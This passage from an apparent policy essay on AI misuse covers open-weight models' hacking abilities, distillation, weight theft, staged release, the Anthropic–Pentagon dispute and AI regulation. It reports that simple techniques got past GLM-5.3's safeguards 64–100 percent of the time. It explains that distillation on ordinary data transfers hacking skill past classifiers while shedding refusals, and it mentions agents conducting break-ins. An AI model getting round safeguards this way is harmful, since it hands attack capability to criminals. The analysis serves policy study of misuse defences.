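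*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one network Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, too few attempts to rank them. Neither completed the attack on the hardest network, although two newer OpenAI models had. Kimi refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42. The networks had no defenders, so the results may not carry over to a well-guarded company.

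Moonshot had tried to prevent some of this. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the company deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing the weights. Breaking into a network takes many other skills, so the reduction may have worked as intended and still left the model very capable of attacking networks.

None of these figures can be used to estimate the gap in biology, and AISI warns against making that inference from its cyber tests. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biology questions than US models did, but it didn't check whether the answers were correct. The gpt-oss study is some evidence of a short gap, since the altered model roughly matched o3 on SecureBio's tests about four months after o3's release. That was more than a year ago, and the size of the gap in biology in late 2026 is unknown.

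### How much time this buys

If closed models reach some dangerous ability at time $t_c$ and an open-weight model reaches it at $t_o$, safeguards on the closed models can keep it from the public for at most

$$t_o - t_c$$

For hacking, this has recently been about four to seven months, but it will be shorter if any closed model with that ability has weak safeguards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Martin, expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

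A delay of several months is useful but short compared with the nearly two years that maintainers might need to clear Project Glasswing's backlog. But the delay recurs with each new level of ability, so defenders with access to the best closed models can stay a few months ahead as long as the gap between open and closed models lasts.

The first real test of this came with GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model can build complete exploits by itself, about five months after Anthropic announced that ability in Mythos Preview. Simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, but the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. These researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but outsiders have also found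 the model dangerous. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a study in which researchers used GLM-5.3 to turn published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update. They did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

It is less clear how much harm has followed. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued in the autumn that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos had become public in April. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and little seemed to have changed. Then a wave of critical vulnerabilities, which people called "Black October", affected widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stands by the earlier view that such a release speeds up existing risks without changing their nature, but admits to being nervous about it.

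The wave of disclosed vulnerabilities doesn't settle the question. Defenders often find such vulnerabilities first, and Lambert points out that an attacker with a Firefox exploit still has to get people to visit a malicious website. But a month without reported break-ins was never much evidence of safety, because victims may take longer than a month to discover one.

### Distillation and theft

Capability can also spread without the original developer publishing anything. In distillation, someone collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model to imitate them. In the simplest form, training minimises

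$$-\log p_S(y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is a question, $y$ is the strong model's answer and $p_S$ is the probability that the weaker model gives to that answer. Alpaca, the cheap Stanford model, learned from 52,000 examples that an OpenAI model had written.

Someone copying a model can train the copy only on answers to ordinary programming and mathematics questions, and the resulting skill will carry over to hacking. Classifiers that look for dangerous content would miss this. The copy also doesn't inherit the original's refusals unless the copier includes them in the training data.

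Distillation has limits. The weaker model must be large enough to learn from the stronger model's answers, and collecting millions of answers takes many accounts, which the developer may notice. A developer can also deny copiers the best source by keeping its strongest model to itself or giving only a few customers access. This is one reason restricted access may maintain the gap for longer than safeguards on a public model would.

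Anyone who steals the weights gets the full capability at once. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Maier. At one byte per weight, a model of that size would fit on an ordinary hard drive, and copying it over a connection of one gigabit a second would take about six hours. If the computers that hold the weights could send out only one megabit a second, the same theft would take about 260 days. The limit would have to leave room for the answers sent to customers, but text takes up very little space.

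Sharing weights with trusted people is much riskier than giving them accounts. In early 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them online. If each recipient has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the file, the chance that at least one of 1,000 does so is

$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 63\%$$

A dishonest user gets some harmful answers before the developer closes their account, whereas a leak of the weights gives everyone the model permanently. A state that stole the weights would probably keep them secret, so the gap between closed and publicly available models might not change at all, even though the state would have escaped every safeguard.

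### The case for openness

The developer's loss of control also benefits honest users. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patient records to an AI company and let it store them for 30 days. The developer also can't change or withdraw the hospital's copy of the model. When the US government's order led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 for 18 days, anyone running an open-weight model could keep using it.

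This matters most outside the United States, where the best closed models are harder to get. A security team in Nairobi can download GLM-5.3 without an American company's approval and start looking for flaws the same day.

Open models also put downward pressure on prices. In AISI's hacking tests, a long run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model made less progress. Low prices help both small charities and criminals. Özcan and colleagues note that there is little direct evidence of how much open-weight models have contributed to the economy, but they think the large gains from open-source software suggest a similar benefit.

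Researchers need weights to study how a model works inside and to test whether its safeguards survive alteration. AISI says some of its safety research depends on them. Without open models, outsiders would have to rely on what a few companies chose to show them.

Defenders also use open models in emergencies. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A company under attack can't wait two weeks for approval to use a hosted model. Hugging Face's head, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, and a hospital can't change its defences in a week the way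 a ransomware gang can change its tactics.

Papadatos's argument is stronger for biology and for software flaws that are slow to repair, while Delangue's is stronger for software that one company can update for everyone.

### Releasing by degrees

In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, reporting under President Biden's executive order, advised the government to monitor open-weight models but not to restrict them. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at that time or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew.

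That was a defensible reading of the evidence in 2024, when the best models could barely complete beginner-level hacking tasks. But it relied on the government noticing a danger in time, and monitoring can't undo a release. Anyone could already get a copy of GLM-5.3 by the time evaluators found that it could build exploits.

Özcan and colleagues propose releasing models in tiers, with the burden of proof on the developer. A developer would open a model further only when there is credible evidence that it can manage the risks. The argument for this is that a developer can always publish the weights later but can't withdraw them once they are out. The drawback is that honest users go without the model in the meantime, and for a very capable model the evidence might never be good enough.

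*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 to trusted partners first. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese company had publicly delayed releasing a model's weights for safety reasons, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Z.ai also said it had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but these protect only its own service. The weights were public by September, so the partners had a head start of a few weeks at most.

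No single country can keep capable open-weight models from attackers. The best American open-weight model trails the best Chinese one by about three months, so a US rule that held back only American releases would currently leave attackers with the better one. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models doesn't cover open ones.

Better safeguards inside the weights would make these decisions easier. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach OpenAI's "High" threshold, and they call for methods that stop users from training a model for particular tasks. Filtering is the most durable method so far, though the evidence comes from small models. The removable modules that Roland and colleagues built might suit open release even better, because a developer could publish the shared network and reserve the virology module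 for vetted laboratories. But Roland and colleagues have yet to test the modules against an attacker like the one OpenAI imagined.

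## Who should prevent misuse: developers, defenders or governments

Premise 4, that the developer is well placed to prevent misuse, applies mainly to companies that host their own models. Even for them, it depends on how they compare with others who can prevent harm, such as email providers, DNA suppliers, health authorities and the police. Some of these may do it better or more cheaply.

### The case for the developer

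NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guide for AI companies, concentrates on the developers that first build a model because they know most about its design and abilities, can act early enough to reduce the risk in every product later built on it, and control how it first reaches other people. A developer that hosts its model also sees the requests and can change the safeguards for every user at once. For example, when Anthropic replaced Fable 5's cyber classifier in the summer, customers didn't have to install anything.

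Legal scholars have a principle that responsibility should fall on the "least cost avoider", whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. Suppose 1,000 hospitals could each prevent a kind of attack by spending $100,000, and an AI company could prevent the same attacks with a classifier costing $5 million. The company should act, because the hospitals would spend a total of $100 million. But if the classifier also blocked honest work worth $200 million, it would be cheaper for the hospitals to stop the attacks. The developer's cost therefore includes the cost of false positives, even though its customers bear most of it.

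The draft also says that developers may lack expertise in weapons, since governments guard much of the relevant information, and that they can't realistically imitate an attacker's resources and patience. It adds that existing controls on dangerous materials may do much more to limit the real risk. NIST therefore gives smaller roles to cloud companies, app stores, sites that host models, outside evaluators, government agencies and the public.

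### Context the model lacks

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model. One of their examples is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email itself may be an ordinary message about a deadline, and the criminal doesn't have to show the model the malicious web page or attachment. The only way to guarantee that a model never writes a phishing email would therefore be to make it refuse to write any emails.

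Disinformation raises the same difficulty. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had 50 times the effect of false ones. A propagandist could ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. A model that resisted every jailbreak would still write these summaries and the phishing email. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences should be placed where attackers use the model's output. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which have improved over decades and work whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

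Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first included sexual images of adults made without consent, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented. Many developers have their models refuse all nude images anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that trade-off as worthwhile. If a blanket refusal can be worthwhile when the model lacks context, the decision depends on how much harm it prevents and how many legitimate uses it blocks. A developer could defend blocking some virology questions on the same grounds.

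The essay also weakens the case for refusal training more than it weakens premise 4. A developer has information that its model lacks, such as who holds an account and what else that account has done. Narayanan and Kapoor think catching misuse afterwards is much easier than building safety into a model, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests together and may be able to match them with an attack that has already happened. They suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse, citing the least-cost-avoider principle.

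Part of the argument has weakened since 2024, when a criminal typically took text from a chatbot and used it elsewhere. The hackers in Anthropic's recent threat reports had agents carry out the attacks. An agent that is copying a company's files can't be sure that the company hasn't given permission, but it has more context than a model drafting an email about a deadline.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply from May 2024, argues that some measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) make a related distinction in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. Engineers work on downstream safety when they assess a self-driving car for particular roads and speed limits. Researchers studying frontier models work mostly on upstream safety, testing, for instance, whether a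 model will explain how to make a bomb, regardless of where it is used. A general-purpose model has no fixed set of uses, so nobody can do all the downstream work in advance.

Narayanan and Kapoor also recommend that outsiders lead the search for dangerous abilities. A developer may prefer not to find out that its model can be turned into a hacking tool, because if it can't prevent this, it must either withhold the model or admit to releasing it knowingly. Developers sometimes test for such abilities anyway, as OpenAI did in its worst-case study of gpt-oss, though those results were reassuring enough to support the release.

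### Resilience

In November 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan returned to the subject with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announces a research organisation called STABL and argues for a broad portfolio of defences, of which alignment is only one part. They call resilience the most neglected part and want it to become central. Resilience is society's ability to withstand an attack and recover from it, for instance by keeping backups, installing fixes quickly and detecting outbreaks early.

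They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they do not want to rely on aligning models or keeping them away from malicious users. The evidence on open-weight models supports their view. If safeguards on closed models keep a hacking ability from the public for only four to seven months, society needs some other protection after that.

But Kapoor and colleagues also argue that the slow pace of change in people and organisations will limit how fast AI transforms society. That slowness also limits resilience, which depends on changes by hospitals, health ministries and volunteer software projects. Criminal gangs have less bureaucracy to slow them down. Months after Project Glasswing used the best available model to find software flaws, maintainers had fixed only a small share of those reported to them. Resilience may be the only lasting defence, but it takes time to build,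 and for now safeguards and restricted access are among the few ways to gain that time.

Defending against misuse also burdens people who had no part in building AI. Since anyone can now generate a realistic video, viewers have had to stop treating realism as a sign that a video is genuine. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers, who profit from the good uses of AI, are morally obliged to bear some of the burden of the bad ones, but that there is no legal way to make them do so.

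### A synthetic pathogen, stage by stage

In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell divide misuse into three stages, which they call the "Misuse Chain". First someone gains a harmful capability, then they use it to cause harm, and then the harm has consequences for the victims and the culprit. Their example is pornographic deepfakes, where a developer can block sexual images, a social network can remove them, and a court can punish whoever made them.

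The same stages apply to someone who wants to build a dangerous virus from DNA bought by post.

| Stage | Measure | Who acts | Evidence they have | Honest people it hinders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining the capability | model safeguards | AI developer | requests, answers, account records | biologists and students |
| Causing harm | screening of DNA orders | companies that sell synthetic DNA | the exact sequence and the customer's identity | researchers who order flagged sequences |
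| The harm's effects | disease monitoring, vaccines, treatment, prosecution | health authorities and police | sick people, samples of the virus | few, except during emergency restrictions |

A DNA supplier has better evidence of a user's intent than an AI developer does. Any student might ask how viruses assemble, but few people have a legitimate reason to order a stretch of the smallpox genome. Suppliers that screen orders compare each one with a list of dangerous sequences and check who is buying. Some suppliers don't screen, and an attacker could split an order among several. AI can also help attackers evade screening. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that toxins redesigned with AI could get past the software suppliers use, and that a small share still got through after the software was patched.

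Public health measures don't depend on recognising an attacker. They also protect against natural epidemics, so a government can justify paying for them even if nobody attempts an attack. However, doctors notice an outbreak only once people are ill.

Anderljung and Hazell find that measures early in the chain tend to be the least targeted and so obstruct the most legitimate use. They prefer to intervene late where that works. Restricting a capability makes most sense when the harm is especially severe, other measures are not enough on their own, and developers can target the restriction narrowly. Pathogens clearly meet the first condition and probably the second. The third was doubtful when Fable 5 launched with almost all of biology blocked, but it has become easier to meet as classifiers and trusted access have improved.

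Whether the measures can replace one another depends on how good each is. In a simple model, the expected number of deaths is

$$E = E_0 \times a \times b \times c$$

where $E_0$ is the number with no defences, $a$ is the share of attackers whom the model's safeguards fail to stop, $b$ is the share of those who also get past DNA screening, and $c$ is the share of deaths that public health measures fail to prevent. Suppose that $E_0$ is 10,000, $a$ is 0.1, $b$ is 0.2 and $c$ is 0.5. Then 100 people die. Without the model's safeguards 1,000 would, so the safeguards save 900 lives. If DNA screening were much better and $b$ were only 0.01, the same safeguards would save 45.

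A developer's safeguards therefore matter most where the later defences are weak. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for phishing, because email filters already stop most of it and leave little for a model's refusals to prevent. No comparable filter exists for a new virus. The later defences, in turn, matter most when the developer's safeguards don't apply, as when someone runs an equally capable open-weight model. Then $a$ is 1, and protection depends entirely on the DNA suppliers and the health authorities.

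### Who decides what is malicious

To prevent misuse, someone has to decide which uses count as misuse. Developers do this in their usage policies, and few people object when those policies forbid extortion or making nerve agents. The decision is harder when the customer is a government and the use is legal. Defining misuse as use intended to cause harm doesn't settle these cases, because soldiers intend to harm an enemy and the law often permits it.

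In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over whether a developer should restrict how the government uses its model. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national-security customers but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon (now officially the Department of War), told the department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept that term. Anthropic refused. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Croxton's *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (2026)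 notes that this label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to hostile governments.

Anthropic held that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon argued that it could not depend on a product whose maker might stop it working during an operation. It cited Anthropic's ability to change Claude's guardrails and weights, and an executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to the court linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

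Hegseth had used two different laws, so two courts heard the dispute. On August 27, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation. Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that Lin ruled the designation was not based on a credible threat and was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism during the negotiations. The Constitution protects such speech, so she permanently barred the administration from enforcing its measures against the company, including a government-wide ban on Claude, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic*.

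On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) interprets a 2018 law that defines supply-chain risk as the risk that anyone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks can count as manipulation, whatever the motive. Anthropic objected that it can't turn Claude off remotely. The judges answered that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. They also rejected the free-speech claim, finding that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI regulation.

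Judge Karen Henderson argued in dissent that "manipulate" should refer to sabotage or deceit, as the other verbs in the definition do. In Henderson's view, a company that openly enforces restrictions it has announced is doing neither. Henderson also warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

The two rulings are legally compatible, since the appeals court had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the other, narrower statute. The rulings are harder to reconcile on the facts, because Lin found retaliation where the majority found a contract disagreement.

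Neither court decided whether autonomous weapons or mass surveillance are misuse. The majority left the president and the secretary to "determine how best to balance the competing risks" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). A good argument for this is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. However, the Pentagon could have addressed much of its concern by buying a different model. The designation also covers contractors who use Claude in their work for the department. The majority accepted this as a clean break that avoided a slow inquiry into each contractor's use, but it gives the next supplier far more to lose by refusing.

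The dispute also complicates premise 4. A developer is well placed to prevent misuse because it can change its model's behaviour for every user, but the majority treated that power as a threat to the customer. In June the government had forced Fable 5 offline because it considered the safeguards too weak, while in this dispute it penalised the company for restrictions it considered too strong.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). CCIA, an industry association, shares some of this concern. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticises the uncertainty the ruling creates for contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive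 Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### What is voluntary and what is law

Lawmakers have largely accepted premise 4, since the main rules and proposals on AI misuse put their duties on developers. These measures differ in how much a developer must do and who checks that it has been done.

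| Measure | Status | Duty on the developer | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' safety frameworks | voluntary | follow its own thresholds and safeguards | the company, and any outsiders it invites |
| NIST's draft guidance | voluntary | none; seven recommended objectives | nobody |
| EU code of practice | voluntary way to comply with a binding law | assess and reduce severe risks, report on each model and on serious incidents | the European Commission's AI Office |
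| California's SB 53 | law | publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents | the state's emergency office receives reports; its attorney general can sue |
| US executive order of June 2, 2026 | voluntary for companies | none; may share advanced models before release | the federal government, for models it receives |
| FRONTIER Act | proposed | evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | a new regulator in the Commerce Department |
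| MONITOR Act | proposed | obtain approval before releasing an advanced model | a new regulator in the Commerce Department |
| SAFE AI Act | discussion draft | admit government evaluators, accept some liability | a new regulator in the Commerce Department |

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are examples of rules that companies set for themselves. Each defines dangerous levels of capability, such as OpenAI's "High" threshold, and the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. Each company writes its own thresholds, decides whether a model has crossed them and can change them later.

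NIST's guidance covers similar topics in more detail. Its objectives are to identify the risk of misuse, plan for it, protect the model from theft, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor for misuse afterwards, and disclose these practices. It considers only marginal risk, and it acknowledges that a company could follow every recommendation and still see its model misused. The draft appeared in January 2025, the same month President Trump revoked the order that had called for it.

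The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to do this and lists cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the risks to assess. A company may decline to sign the code, as Meta did, but must then show that it meets the law by other means. The Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

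California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes companies' voluntary safety promises legally binding by requiring large developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and comply with it. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But the state doesn't set the level of safety, so a company can comply with a weak framework by doing little, although anyone can read the framework and criticize it.

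Both laws single out models by the computing power used to train them. SB 53 applies above $10^{26}$ operations, a threshold Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers chose rather arbitrarily, and the EU presumes a serious risk above $10^{25}$. The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier training example would fall below both thresholds, even if distillation had given it some of a stronger model's hacking skill.

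The voluntary reviews under the June 2026 order leave out open-weight models, the ones for which a check before release matters most.

Congress may go further. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares the three proposals in the table, none of which had become law by December 4. All three would let the government block a dangerous model and would leave stricter state laws in place. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least strict, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act most resembles how governments license medicines. However, an American regulator could not stop a company in Beijing from publishing its models' weights.

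The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three with a Republican backer. It would make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to other people, which would presumably include harm from an agent that broke into a company by mistake. It apparently would not cover deliberate misuse, such as fraud by a customer, so victims of such misuse would gain no new claim against the developer. Most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law.
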